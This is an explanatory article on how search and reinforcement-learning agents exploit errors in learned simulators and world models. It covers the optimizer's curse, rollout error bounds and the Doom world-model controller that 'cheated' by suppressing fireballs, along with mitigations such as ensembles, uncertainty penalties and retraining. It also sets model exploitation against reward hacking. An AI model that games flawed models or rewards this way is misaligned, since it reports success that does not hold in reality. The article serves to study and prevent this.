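# Discovery agents exploiting errors in learned simulators and world models

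## What is a learned simulator, and what does it mean to exploit one?

A learned simulator is a neural network trained on examples of a system's behavior to predict how that system will evolve or respond. People build them mainly for speed. *Global properties of the energy landscape* (Cărare, Thiemann and colleagues, 2025) mapped the stable shapes of six small molecules with quantum calculations that took more than 100,000 processor hours. Testing a trained network on the same map takes a few hours at most.

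Learned simulators have different names depending on their use. An *emulator* imitates either a measured physical system or a conventional numerical solver of known physical equations. That solver is called the emulator's *reference solver*. A *world model* is a learned simulator in which a reinforcement-learning agent plans or trains. A *surrogate* scores candidate designs, such as materials or molecules, without simulating how they change over time.

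A network's predictions take little compute, so it is easy to search through many of them, and a search can find behavior that the network predicts but the real system never shows. Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attractor*, searched an emulator of a turbulent fluid for such cases. The solver that generated their training data stirs the fluid at large scales while viscosity drains energy at small ones, so the total energy fluctuates, but gains and losses balance on average. The search started from a state in the training data and altered it over thirty small steps, each in the direction that made the emulator's next prediction violate physics more, by changing the total energy or by compressing an incompressible fluid. The alteration stayed at 5 percent of the size of the original state, and the search did not use the solver. Even without a search, the emulator could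 go badly wrong. In runs that failed, the energy grew about sevenfold in roughly the time a large eddy takes to turn over once, with nothing in the flow to supply it.

Chemistry is a stricter case because the energy should balance exactly. If the atoms of a molecule move and then return to their starting positions, the forces between them have done no net work. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, examined networks that learn from quantum calculations but predict forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy. The design of these networks does not guarantee that the net work around a closed loop is zero. When it is not zero, a molecule that travels the loop in one direction returns to its starting shape with extra energy. A program that searches for the molecule's resting shape by following the forces may circle such a loop forever.

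Both cases are *artifacts*, apparent phenomena that come from *model error* rather than discoveries about fluids or molecules. Model error is the difference between what a learned simulator predicts and what the system it imitates would do.

### Training, rollouts and the reach of the data

Training starts from recorded transitions. Each one pairs a *state*, meaning a full description of the system at one moment, with the state one step later. For a fluid the state might be the velocity and pressure at every grid point; for a robot, the angles and speeds of its joints. If something acts on the system in between, the record includes that action too. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, adjust the parameters φ of a network f to minimize the average squared error

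(1/|D|) Σ ‖s(t+1) − f_φ(s(t), a(t))‖²

where D is the set of recorded transitions, s(t) the state at step t and a(t) the action. The fluid emulator's training loss has the same form without the action.

The sum includes only recorded transitions. If a state never occurs in D, the sum constrains the network's predictions there only to the extent that smoothness ties them to its predictions at nearby states.

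To predict more than one step ahead, the user repeatedly feeds the network its own output, a process called a *rollout*. Each step's error becomes part of the next step's input, and after enough steps the network is working on states that no training run contained. Dai and colleagues measured what happens to a small random disturbance. One step of the solver shrank it to about 42 percent of its size, because viscosity smooths out fine detail, but the emulator left comparable fine-scale content at 104 percent. The emulator's training data came from undisturbed flows and held almost no examples of such a disturbance dying away.

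An accuracy figure therefore applies to a particular region of inputs, usually the one the training data came from, and errors can rise sharply outside it. Cărare and colleagues' molecular networks, trained on simulated thermal motion, predicted further samples of that motion well. But their errors in energy and force were two orders of magnitude larger at the molecules' equilibrium shapes and at the transition states between them.

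### Agents and their objectives

The vocabulary for searching a simulator comes largely from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behavior by trial and error. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a *reward* is a number that scores each step. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and below 1. The planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. An agent with a γ close to 1 therefore depends on long rollouts, where the simulator is least accurate.

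The simulator is trained to minimize prediction error, while the agent is trained to maximize reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists this mismatch among the limitations of the method. A simulator can have a small average error and still be wrong in the few situations where a policy collects most of its reward.

A *discovery agent* is a program that chooses experiments or simulated states to find new phenomena or laws. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes such systems from predictive models, which are used to answer questions people have posed and do not choose what to investigate. King's early example is Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments itself and revised its hypotheses based on the results. King also argues that science suits AI because "nature is honest", meaning that nobody is trying to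 fool the scientist. A search that favors extreme predictions will pick out a learned simulator's errors about as effectively as an opponent would, even though the simulator has no intent to deceive. Projected gradient ascent, the procedure that Dai and colleagues ran on their emulator, is a standard way of attacking image classifiers.

### Missing data and real randomness

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, by Chua, Calandra and colleagues, gives the usual definitions of two kinds of uncertainty in a prediction. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the system or its measurement, such as sensor noise, and more data will not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too little data to settle how the system behaves, and it would vanish with unlimited data.

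Whether a simulator is deterministic or random depends partly on what it receives as input. The turbulence solver is deterministic once its user records the random stirring. The emulator never receives the stirring, so part of the next state is random given its inputs.

A single network can learn to report aleatoric uncertainty by predicting a spread of outcomes instead of a single one. Chua and colleagues point out that this spread takes arbitrary values far from the training examples, so it can't be used to detect missing data. The common tool for estimating epistemic uncertainty is an *ensemble*, several networks that learn the same task separately. Kurutach and colleagues give every network the same data but different starting weights and a different order of examples. Chua and colleagues also vary the data, drawing a random resample of the records for each of five networks. Where data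 are plentiful, the networks agree because the data constrain their predictions. Elsewhere their predictions tend to differ, and this *ensemble disagreement* is a sign that data are missing.

The distinction matters for exploration. Chua and colleagues warn that an agent that seeks out high uncertainty of any kind may keep returning to a source of pure noise, from which it can learn nothing.

### What a search can find

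Suppose a discovery agent reports that the fluid in its emulator does something strange. This may be an artifact of the emulator, or *unfamiliar behavior* that the known equations produce but nobody has noticed. The most exciting possibility is a *departure from the known equations*, something that happens in nature but that the equations do not produce. Running the reference solver from the same starting state and doing the physical experiment can help determine which it is.

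| Finding | Reference solver | Physical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Does not reproduce it | Does not show it |
| Unfamiliar behavior | Reproduces it | Shows it, if the equations hold there |
| Departure from the known equations | Does not reproduce it | Shows it |

The same search can turn up both artifacts and unfamiliar behavior. Cărare and colleagues ran one exploration program on every learned molecular model they tested. It found some of the passes between shapes that appear in the quantum calculations, though it missed more than half of them with each model. It also found stable structures that are chemically wrong, including some with hydrogen atoms that had more than one bond. The program found no such structures when it ran on a conventional approximate quantum method. Extra training data from the paths between shapes sharply reduced the errors in energy and force, but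 the networks trained on it had more false structures, so low error on a test set evidently doesn't mean that a model is free of artifacts.

As the table shows, comparison with the reference solver does not separate an artifact from a real departure from the equations, because the solver reproduces neither. Only the experiment can separate them. Until someone does it, which explanation to believe depends on where the training data came from.

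An emulator trained only on a solver's output gets information about the solver's equations but none about where nature deviates from them. When the emulator contradicts the solver, it has made an error. That error could match a real effect by luck, but the emulator's prediction is no evidence of new physics. This conclusion follows from how training works, not from experiments. Such an emulator can still lead to useful discoveries, because solvers can produce a great deal that nobody has looked at.

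If an emulator learns from measurements and nature deviates from the textbook equations in the measured range, the deviation is in the training data, and the network may detect it before a person does. But the data also contain instrument errors, and beyond the measured range the network is extrapolating like any other. A claimed deviation deserves more weight when it lies among the measurements, where someone can check the raw records for it without using the network.

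Reference solvers are also approximations, with finite grids and simplified terms, so a result that the solver confirms could still come from an error in the solver.

### Model exploitation and reward hacking

*Model exploitation* is optimization that scores well in a learned simulator because of model error and fails in the real system. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing world models, similarly describes a policy that finds transitions the model misestimates and earns returns that do not carry over to the true environment. Exploitation requires no cunning, because the optimizer moves toward higher scores and the score does not distinguish an error from a success.

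Exploiting a simulator's errors differs from reward hacking, where the objective is wrong and would be wrong even in a perfect simulator. Suppose an agent is rewarded for large energy swings in a fluid because its designers hope these will point to new phenomena. The agent could just stir the fluid harder, which is reward hacking because the physics is right but the objective is poor. If it instead finds a state where the emulator creates energy, it is exploiting an error in the learned dynamics, and only this second problem would be fixed by making the dynamics more accurate.

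*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a disagreement between two models of the dynamics over which of two policies is better, and hacking as the same kind of disagreement between two reward functions. It also gives an example of hacking without exploitation. In it, the intended reward is given for pressing one button and the mistaken reward for pressing another, whatever state the system is in. The two rewards favor opposite behavior, but no error in the dynamics could mislead the agent, because its reward never depends on what happens next.

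### Where the term comes from

The problem is older than the phrase, and appears in Schneider's 1996 paper *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*. Schneider simulated a cart that had to move to a target while balancing a pole. A controller that treated its model, learned from 50 data points, as correct succeeded from 12 units away but crashed from further out. The best path according to the model ran far outside the data. A version that took the model's uncertainty into account started from 17 units away and never dropped the pole. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites this paper as an early use of "exploit", but in Schneider's title and abstract the word refers to making good use of uncertainty estimates, not to a policy benefiting from the model's errors.

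In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) used the term "model bias" for the assumption that a learned model resembles reality closely enough, and traced the term to work from the 1990s. They wrote that once a long prediction leaves the training data, its values are "essentially arbitrary, but they are claimed with full confidence".

The modern sense arrived with deep neural networks. Kurutach and colleagues reported in 2018 that policies tend to "exploit regions where insufficient data is available", and that the usual safeguards against overfitting did not prevent this. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known example under the heading "Cheating the World Model", in which an agent learned to stop monsters from shooting in a learned copy of a video game. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used "model exploitation" as a set phrase and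 reported that an ensemble, combined with short rollouts that start from real recorded states, was enough to prevent it in its experiments.

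## Why does optimization find the places where a learned simulator is wrong?

Even a simulator with no overall bias will, on average, overrate the candidate that scores highest in it. Suppose it scores many candidates, and each score is the candidate's true value plus a random error that averages zero. The top candidate usually scores highest partly because it is good and partly because its error is large and positive. Its score is therefore too high on average, although the score of a randomly chosen candidate is not. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*, a term from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

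The effect is easiest to see when the candidates are equally good. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes an equivalent case, an auction where several bidders estimate the value of one item and the highest estimate wins. The estimates differ only in their errors, so the bidder with the most positive error always wins. If one of ten bidders knows the exact value, that bidder wins only when the other nine all guess too low, about once in 500 auctions.

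### How large is the overestimate?

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call the overestimate a "selection tax" and prove bounds on it. Let N be the number of candidates and σ the spread of the errors, roughly their standard deviation. If the errors average zero and their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the expected overestimate of the top-scoring candidate is at most

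2σ√(ln N)

This holds even when the errors of different candidates are correlated. Ma and Zhao also show that the overestimate can't be much smaller in general. When all candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, it is at least

(1 − 1/e) σ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

where Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability 1/N.

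With a million candidates, √(ln N) is about 3.72, so the upper bound is 7.4σ, and Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) is about 4.75, so the lower bound is 3.0σ. The largest of a million independent normal errors is about 4.9σ on average, which is between the two bounds. For a thousand candidates the average is about 3.2σ, so searching a thousand times as many candidates raises the overestimate by only about half, while doubling σ doubles it.

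Real candidates differ in quality, and a large true advantage can outweigh an error. *Decision System Engineering* uses the term *reliability* for the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. If quality and error are both normally distributed, error makes up a tenth of the winner's lead over the average candidate when reliability is 0.9, and half of the lead when reliability is 0.5.

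### An accurate surrogate can still make the worst choice

People often judge a surrogate by its R², which measures how closely its predictions match the true values and equals 1 for a perfect match. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can have an R² arbitrarily close to 1 and still lead a search to the worst candidate. In their construction, half the candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The surrogate is exact except for one worthless candidate, which it scores slightly above 1. With a million candidates and a false score of 1.1, R² is 0.999995, yet the search picks the worthless candidate.

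A surrogate can also have a terrible R² and still rank the best candidate first. If two candidates are worth 0 and 1 and the surrogate scores them 0 and 11, R² is −199, but the better candidate still gets the higher score.

Another of their theorems compares surrogates with the same mean squared error. Suppose one candidate out of 10,000 is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Surrogate A's score for every candidate is off by 0.02, which is too little to change which candidate scores highest. Surrogate B scores every candidate correctly except for one worthless candidate, which it gives a 2. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0004, but choosing the highest-scoring candidate under B selects the worthless one.

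These examples prove only that a good accuracy figure can't guarantee a good choice. To test how well R² predicts the quality of a choice, Ma and Zhao trained 432 surrogates on three tasks where they already knew the true value of every candidate. Two tasks were tuning the settings of a machine-learning program, and the third was choosing among 15,625 neural network designs. For each surrogate they measured the *regret*, meaning the true value lost by taking the candidate it ranked highest out of 100 instead of the best one. The rank correlation between R² and regret was 0.59 to 0.80 in magnitude on the tuning tasks but only 0.33 to 0.38 on the network designs. Tests of the surrogates' own top choices predicted regret much better.

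Picking the candidate with the highest predicted score did not always select one the model had overrated. On one tuning task, some random forests and nearest-neighbor models substantially overrated up to a third of randomly chosen candidates, yet the chance that their top choice was one of those overrated candidates fell to zero as the number of candidates grew. This is probably because these methods average the values in their training data, so they can't predict a score above the best one they were trained on. Linear models can predict higher scores, and their results were erratic. On the other tuning task, two linear models trained by the same recipe each overrated about a quarter of random candidates, but when choosing among 1,000, one never picked an overrated candidate and the other always did.

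The harm can be considerable when nobody checks the chosen setting. Ma and Zhao trained a linear surrogate on only the worse half of the settings for one program, then used it to choose from all of them. It predicted a score of 0.43 for the chosen setting, but the true score was 0.34.

### Why the errors are larger where the search goes

In the cases so far, the errors averaged zero and had the same spread everywhere. A learned simulator's errors tend to be larger away from its training data, and a search for record scores often leads there.

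A gradient-based search follows the slope of the predicted score, which is the slope of the true value plus the slope of the simulator's error. Far from the best design, the true value may be steep enough to determine the search's direction. It flattens out near the best design, so the slope of the error increasingly determines where the search goes next.

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia et al., 2026) recorded searches of this kind on aircraft wings. Optimizers and language-model agents looked for wing shapes with a high ratio of lift to drag. They could use a surrogate that scores a wing in about a second, and 32 evaluations by a conventional fluid-dynamics solver, which took about 30 processor-core hours each. In one run, an agent found a new wing that raised the surrogate's score from 32.76 to 35.70. The solver's score rose only from 32.06 to 33.15, so the overestimate grew from 0.70 to 2.55. In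 another run, the agent moved to a wing that the surrogate scored higher than the last one (19.08 versus 18.30) but the solver scored lower (15.74 versus 16.04). In a third run, however, the surrogate's scores stayed within 0.5 percent of the solver's on three successive wings.

One conventional optimizer made 4,096 surrogate predictions, then sent its 32 highest-scoring wings to the solver without learning from the results. In ten runs at the lowest of three lift targets, it never got a valid score. The surrogate was trained only on successful solver runs, so its scores did not indicate when the solver would fail. But a failed run doesn't prove that a wing is bad. Many runs failed because the software could not build a computational mesh around the wing. When Yang and colleagues retried 1,913 failed shapes with more mesh layers, the software built meshes for 605 of them.

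A second surrogate, trained on separate data, can give an unbiased score to the first one's choice if the second surrogate's errors average zero for that candidate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves that this check can fail badly when the two models share a bias. One source of shared bias is *regularization*, the usual practice of penalizing complicated models, which pulls predictions toward zero where data are scarce. The bias can be negligible on the historical data but large for the choices that a new policy makes.

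They also simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. By design, no assignment could do better than a random one, but standard methods, which evaluate new assignments with a trained model, reported employment gains of around 60 percent. By the same reasoning, two emulators trained on separate runs of one solver could share an artifact, and their agreement on an effect would then be weak evidence that it is real.

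### Errors over a sequence of steps

An agent that plans ahead has many plans to choose from. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million six-step plans. Many of them share steps, so their errors are correlated, but the agent still picks the plan with the best predicted outcome. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that compounding error is a decision problem as well as a prediction problem, since a planner may give a high value to a sequence that would never succeed in reality.

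The errors also build up during each rollout. Let η be the largest error the simulator makes in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which the real system can stretch the difference between two states in one step. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that after k steps the error is at most

η(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

After 50 steps this is just under 10η if L is 0.9, 50η if L is 1, and about 1,160η if L is 1.1.

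*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) gives a similar bound in which L is the network's stretching factor rather than the real system's. The bound levels off if L is below 1, grows steadily if L equals 1, and grows exponentially if L is above 1.

The first bound needs an η that covers the one-step error at every state the rollout visits, including states far from the training data. The second needs only the error along the real trajectory, which an ordinary test can measure, but the network may amplify differences that the real system would shrink. The turbulence emulator that Dai and colleagues tested seems to have this problem, since it did not damp small disturbances the way the solver does. An emulator like that can do well on one-step tests and still be badly wrong in a long rollout.

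The effect on the agent's total reward can be larger still. Suppose the predicted state is off by η after one step, 2η after two and so on, and the error in each reward is proportional to the error in the state. The total reward error over H steps then grows with H², so doubling the planning horizon roughly quadruples it. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound of this form and shows that errors in predicting the reward itself add up only in proportion to H.

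When the system is random, the simulator predicts probabilities, and the natural measure of its error is the *total variation distance* δ, the share of the probability that it assigns to the wrong next states. The classical simulation lemma bounds how far such errors can distort a policy's predicted total reward. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the original bound is looser than necessary. It adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 1. They instead track how much probability the simulator's distribution still shares with the true one, which is at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps.

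The difference is large over long horizons. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.999, a policy can earn at most 1,000, so the error can't exceed 1,000 either. With δ at 0.01, the original lemma gives an error bound of 9,990, while Lobel and Parr's bound is 909.

A simple example reaches that bound exactly. Suppose a real system has a 1 percent chance at every step of moving permanently from a state that gives a reward of 1 to a state that gives none, and the simulator leaves out this possibility. The predicted total reward is 1,000 and the true one is about 91. An agent seeking steady reward would favor this state because of the error.

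### When the simulator reverses a ranking

If a simulator overestimated every policy by the same amount, the agent would still choose the right one, so the definition of exploitation in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* depends only on how policies rank. Formally, let J(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the real dynamics, and Ĵ(π) its expected total reward in the world model. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

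J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The main theorem is that nearly every wrong world model is exploitable if the set of policies the agent can choose from contains an *open set*, meaning some policy along with every sufficiently small adjustment of its action probabilities. There are two exceptions. One is the *trivial* case, where all policies earn the same under either the real dynamics or the world model. The other is when the world model is *equivalent* to the real dynamics, meaning that it ranks all policies in the same order as the real dynamics does, even if its predictions are wrong.

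The reason involves the gradients of J and Ĵ, which are the directions of change in a policy's action probabilities that raise each one fastest. If these directions differ at some policy, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Say the gradient of J is (1, 0) and the gradient of Ĵ is (1, 1). A small step in the direction (1, −2) raises J and lowers Ĵ by the same amount, so the policies before and after the step rank in opposite orders under the real dynamics and the world model. To avoid this, the two gradients must point the same way at every policy in the open set. The paper proves that the two rankings must then agree on all policies, including those outside the open set, so the world model is equivalent to the real dynamics.

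Considering only good policies does not help, because the theorem still holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one, and for almost deterministic policies. But it proves only that a reversed pair exists, not that an optimizer will find the pair or that the reversal is large. Selection makes an optimizer likely to favor overrated policies, and how much harm this does depends on the simulator.

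### Why a short list of policies is not a guarantee

Choosing from a finite list of policies might avoid the problem. Skalse and colleagues proved an encouraging result for reward functions in 2022. For almost any finite list of policies and any true reward, there is a different, non-trivial reward that changes the ranking without reversing any pair. The proof gradually turns the true reward into its negative, which would reverse every preference. Some preference must become a tie before any has reversed, and the reward at that point meets the requirement.

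This proof does not work for world models. A reward can be any number, so its negative is also a valid reward, but probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. Also, a policy's total reward is a linear function of the rewards but not of the transition probabilities.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an example with two states and two actions where the corresponding guarantee is false. The agent earns 1 for choosing the action that matches the state and 0 otherwise. One policy always matches, another never does, and a third always takes the same action, so it matches in only one state. Whatever the transition probabilities, the first policy is best, the second is worst and the third is in between. Every world model therefore gives the same ranking, so no world model can change the ranking without reversing a pair of policies.

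This example shows only that the guarantee for rewards has no direct counterpart for dynamics. It is not evidence that short lists are dangerous, because no world model in it is exploitable. The paper leaves open whether any simple condition on a finite list would provide a similar guarantee for dynamics.

### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Since small reversals may not matter, the paper also asks how far an agent can plan before a large one becomes possible. Let ε be the largest reversal the designer will tolerate. A world model is *ε-exploitable* if there are two policies where one is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the model. The *safe horizon* is

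H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here δ is the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the model's prediction and the truth. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. If the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most H, the world model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies.

Suppose the model misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability at each step (δ = 0.01), and the designer tolerates a reversal of ε = 1, the most the agent can earn in one step. The square root is √400 = 20 and H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11, so the discount factor can be at most about 0.91.

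The proof starts from a case where the model rates one policy more than ε above another that is actually better by more than ε. The model's errors on the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. Lobel and Parr's bound rules out an error that large up to the safe horizon.

Longer horizons need much better models. When ε is 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ, so a safe horizon of 100 requires δ to be about 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than for a horizon of 11. The requirement is milder if the tolerance grows with the horizon. If the designer accepts reversals worth 10 percent of the most the agent can earn, the same increase in horizon requires δ to be about ten times smaller.

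The formula can't be improved without more information, because in some systems reversals just larger than ε appear as soon as the horizon exceeds H. For a particular system, though, it may be far too cautious. The paper compares pairs of dynamics with three states and a γ of 0.9, along a simple family of policies. For one pair, δ was 0.81 and the bound allowed a reversal of 8.79, but the largest actual reversal was 0.66. Another pair had a smaller δ of 0.64 but a larger actual reversal of 4.35. So the distance between two models may be a poor predictor of which one is more exploitable.

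The formula is also hard to apply to a physics emulator. The theorem covers systems with a finite number of states, but velocity and pressure vary continuously. Since δ is the worst case over all states and actions, an average error on a test set can't establish it. If the emulator and the system are both deterministic, any error in the predicted next state, however small, makes δ equal to 1, because the predicted and true distributions over next states don't overlap. The formula then gives H = 1 + ε. The bounds based on stretching factors are more useful for such an emulator because they depend on the size of the error.

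Optimization does not always exploit a simulator's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that chooses actions by following gradients through a world model. On a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, the predicted rewards stayed close to the actual ones in ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The paper tentatively attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step from the latest observation, which gave errors little time to build up. A discovery agent that runs a long rollout inside an emulator gets no new observations to correct its errors along the way.

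## What happens when agents train inside world models?

In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber used the video game Doom to show how quickly an agent can learn to exploit a world model.

### A learned version of Doom

In the scenario, monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of 750 steps over 100 games counts as solving the task.

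Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 randomly played games of Doom and trained two networks on them. The first compressed each video frame into 64 numbers. The second took those numbers and the player's action, then predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The second network could run an imitation of the game without running Doom itself. They then trained a controller, a simple linear rule with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the imitation. An evolutionary algorithm tried many variations of the parameters and moved toward those that kept the player alive longest.

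In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing during some games. If a fireball started to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in Doom. The controller received the second network's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the memory of the game engine. This access made it easier to find movements that steered the network into states without fireballs.

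### Adding randomness to the model

They responded by making the imitation less predictable. The second network assigns probabilities to several possible next frames, and the program draws one at random. A *temperature* setting, τ, adjusts the probabilities before the draw, usually by raising each to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to 1. If a monster has a 20 percent chance of firing, a temperature of 0.1 lowers that chance to about one in a million, and a temperature of 1.15 raises it to about 23 percent. A higher temperature also makes the fireballs' paths more erratic.

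Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the imitation | Average steps survived in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the imitation of Doom did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which survived 210 steps. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the imitation never fired, whatever the controller did, so the controller didn't have to search for this error and had no reason to learn to dodge.

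At a temperature of 1.15, the imitation was harder than Doom, and the controller scored better in the real game than in training. It also beat the top public leaderboard score of 820, although its scores varied widely between games. At 1.30, the imitation was so hard that the controller learned less.

Choosing the controller with the highest score in the imitation would have meant choosing the one that did worst of the five in the real game. Finding that 1.15 was the best temperature required tests in the real game. A discovery agent with only an emulator could not tune the emulator's randomness this way.

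### Short rollouts from real states

The controller's rollouts in the imitation could last for 2,100 steps. *Model-based policy optimization*, or MBPO, which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses much shorter ones. It repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment, and the program stores what happens.
2. An ensemble of networks trains on the stored data.
3. The program picks stored states at random and runs the current policy from each of them for a few steps inside the learned model.
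4. The policy trains on these short rollouts.

The method can still learn long tasks because the agent also learns a *value function*, an estimate of the total future reward from each state. One predicted step is enough to update a state's value from that of the next state. Over many updates, information about distant rewards spreads backward without the model ever having to predict far ahead. Janner and colleagues found that even one-step rollouts helped considerably. Their agent learned much faster than agents without a model and eventually performed about as well as the best of them.

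Policies often train on 5 to 20 times as many imagined steps as real ones, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The real steps remain important for checking the model's bias. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the stored data both train the model and supply the starting states for rollouts, which therefore begin where the model is likely to be accurate.

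Short rollouts reduce exploitation but do not rule it out. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) argues that MBPO can't eliminate it, and limits its own rollouts to a single step. Even one step can mislead an agent. If a model of a maze wrongly lets the agent pass through a wall into a high-value state, the value function will learn to assign a high value to walking into the wall.

### Penalties for uncertainty

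In MBPO, an agent that has learned to walk into walls soon tries it in the real maze, and the failure enters the training data. *Offline reinforcement learning* lacks this correction because the agent learns from a fixed set of records and doesn't act in the real system until training is over. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give health care and autonomous driving as examples of fields where trial and error is too dangerous or expensive.

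*MOPO* (2020) adapts MBPO to this setting by subtracting a penalty from each predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model may be about action a in state s, and the constant λ sets the size of the penalty. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the method as a single round of MBPO with this altered reward.

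The penalty comes with a guarantee if it is large enough. Let J(π) be a policy's true total reward, Ĵ(π) its predicted total, and U(π) the total uncertainty it meets inside the model. Suppose that the prediction is never off by more than λU(π). Training looks for the policy with the highest Ĵ − λU, which can't exceed that policy's true reward. So if π̂ is the policy that training selects and π is any other,

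J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − λU(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) − λU(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π)

The selected policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is reliable. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 100 for one policy and 80 for another, with penalties of 50 and 5. The first policy's true reward is between 50 and 150, and the second's is between 75 and 85. The agent chooses the second because its lowest possible reward is higher, even though the first may be worth as much as 150.

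The weak point is the assumption that the penalty is large enough, which nobody can confirm without knowing the real system. *Deep autoregressive density nets* reports that the original experiments calculated u from the networks' own predictions of random spread. Those predictions are unreliable far from the training data, so a confidently wrong prediction might incur almost no penalty. Later versions use ensemble disagreement instead. For instance, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) penalizes epistemic uncertainty when training policies for physical robots from recorded data.

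A penalty can also make a planner perform worse. *Dream-MPC* tests a penalty proportional to the average of five networks' estimates of future reward, multiplied by the spread among those estimates. When the researchers added it to an existing planner that controlled a simulated humanoid robot, the score for reaching a point with the left hand fell from 5,037 to 399. With a second planner, the score for reaching fell from 4,125 to 2,279, but the score for balancing on a board rose from 489 to 778. One possible reason for the lower scores is that this penalty grows with the predicted reward, so it is largest for the plans that look best.

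### Stopping where the networks disagree

*MOReL* (2020) takes a stricter approach. Before each imagined step, every network in an ensemble predicts the next state, and the program finds the largest distance between any two predictions. If that distance is below a threshold, the rollout continues. Otherwise the agent receives a negative reward and enters an *absorbing state*, which it can never leave. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this state HALT.

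*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL, which sorts situations into known and unknown, with MOPO, which penalizes uncertainty by degree. A false reward can outweigh MOPO's penalty if it is large enough. Under MOReL, an agent gets no reward in unknown situations, however large the predicted reward, but it is not penalized for model errors in known ones.

MOReL lets the agent use an unrecorded state if the networks agree about what happens there, and no offline algorithm can improve on its worst-case guarantee. But *RENEW* argues that such caution limits exploration and generalization, which are the main reasons for having a model. This objection is especially serious for a discovery agent, because new phenomena may well lie where data are scarce, and an agent that halts there will never report them.

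### Retraining on newly visited states

Another response is to let the agent exploit the model, then correct the model. For tasks harder than their Doom scenario, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed running the trained controller in the real environment, adding the results to the training data, retraining the model and the controller, and repeating this until the agent succeeds. Their experiments needed only one round. They also suggested rewarding the agent for reaching real states that the model predicts badly.

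An exploiting policy is useful here because it reaches situations where the model is wrong. If the controller that suppressed fireballs in the model played the real game, the monsters would fire, and the new records would show them firing in the situations where the model had predicted they wouldn't. Random play might take a long time to produce the same records.

Each correction removes only the errors that the latest policy exploited, and the next policy may exploit others. Every round also requires trials in the real system. These are easy to run in a video game, but a robot has to make physical attempts that may fail, and an emulator requires running the reference solver or an experiment.

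### Learning Minecraft from recordings

By 2025, world models could imitate much richer games than the Doom scenario. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of video of people playing, with their mouse and keyboard actions. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond, or roughly 24,000 actions.

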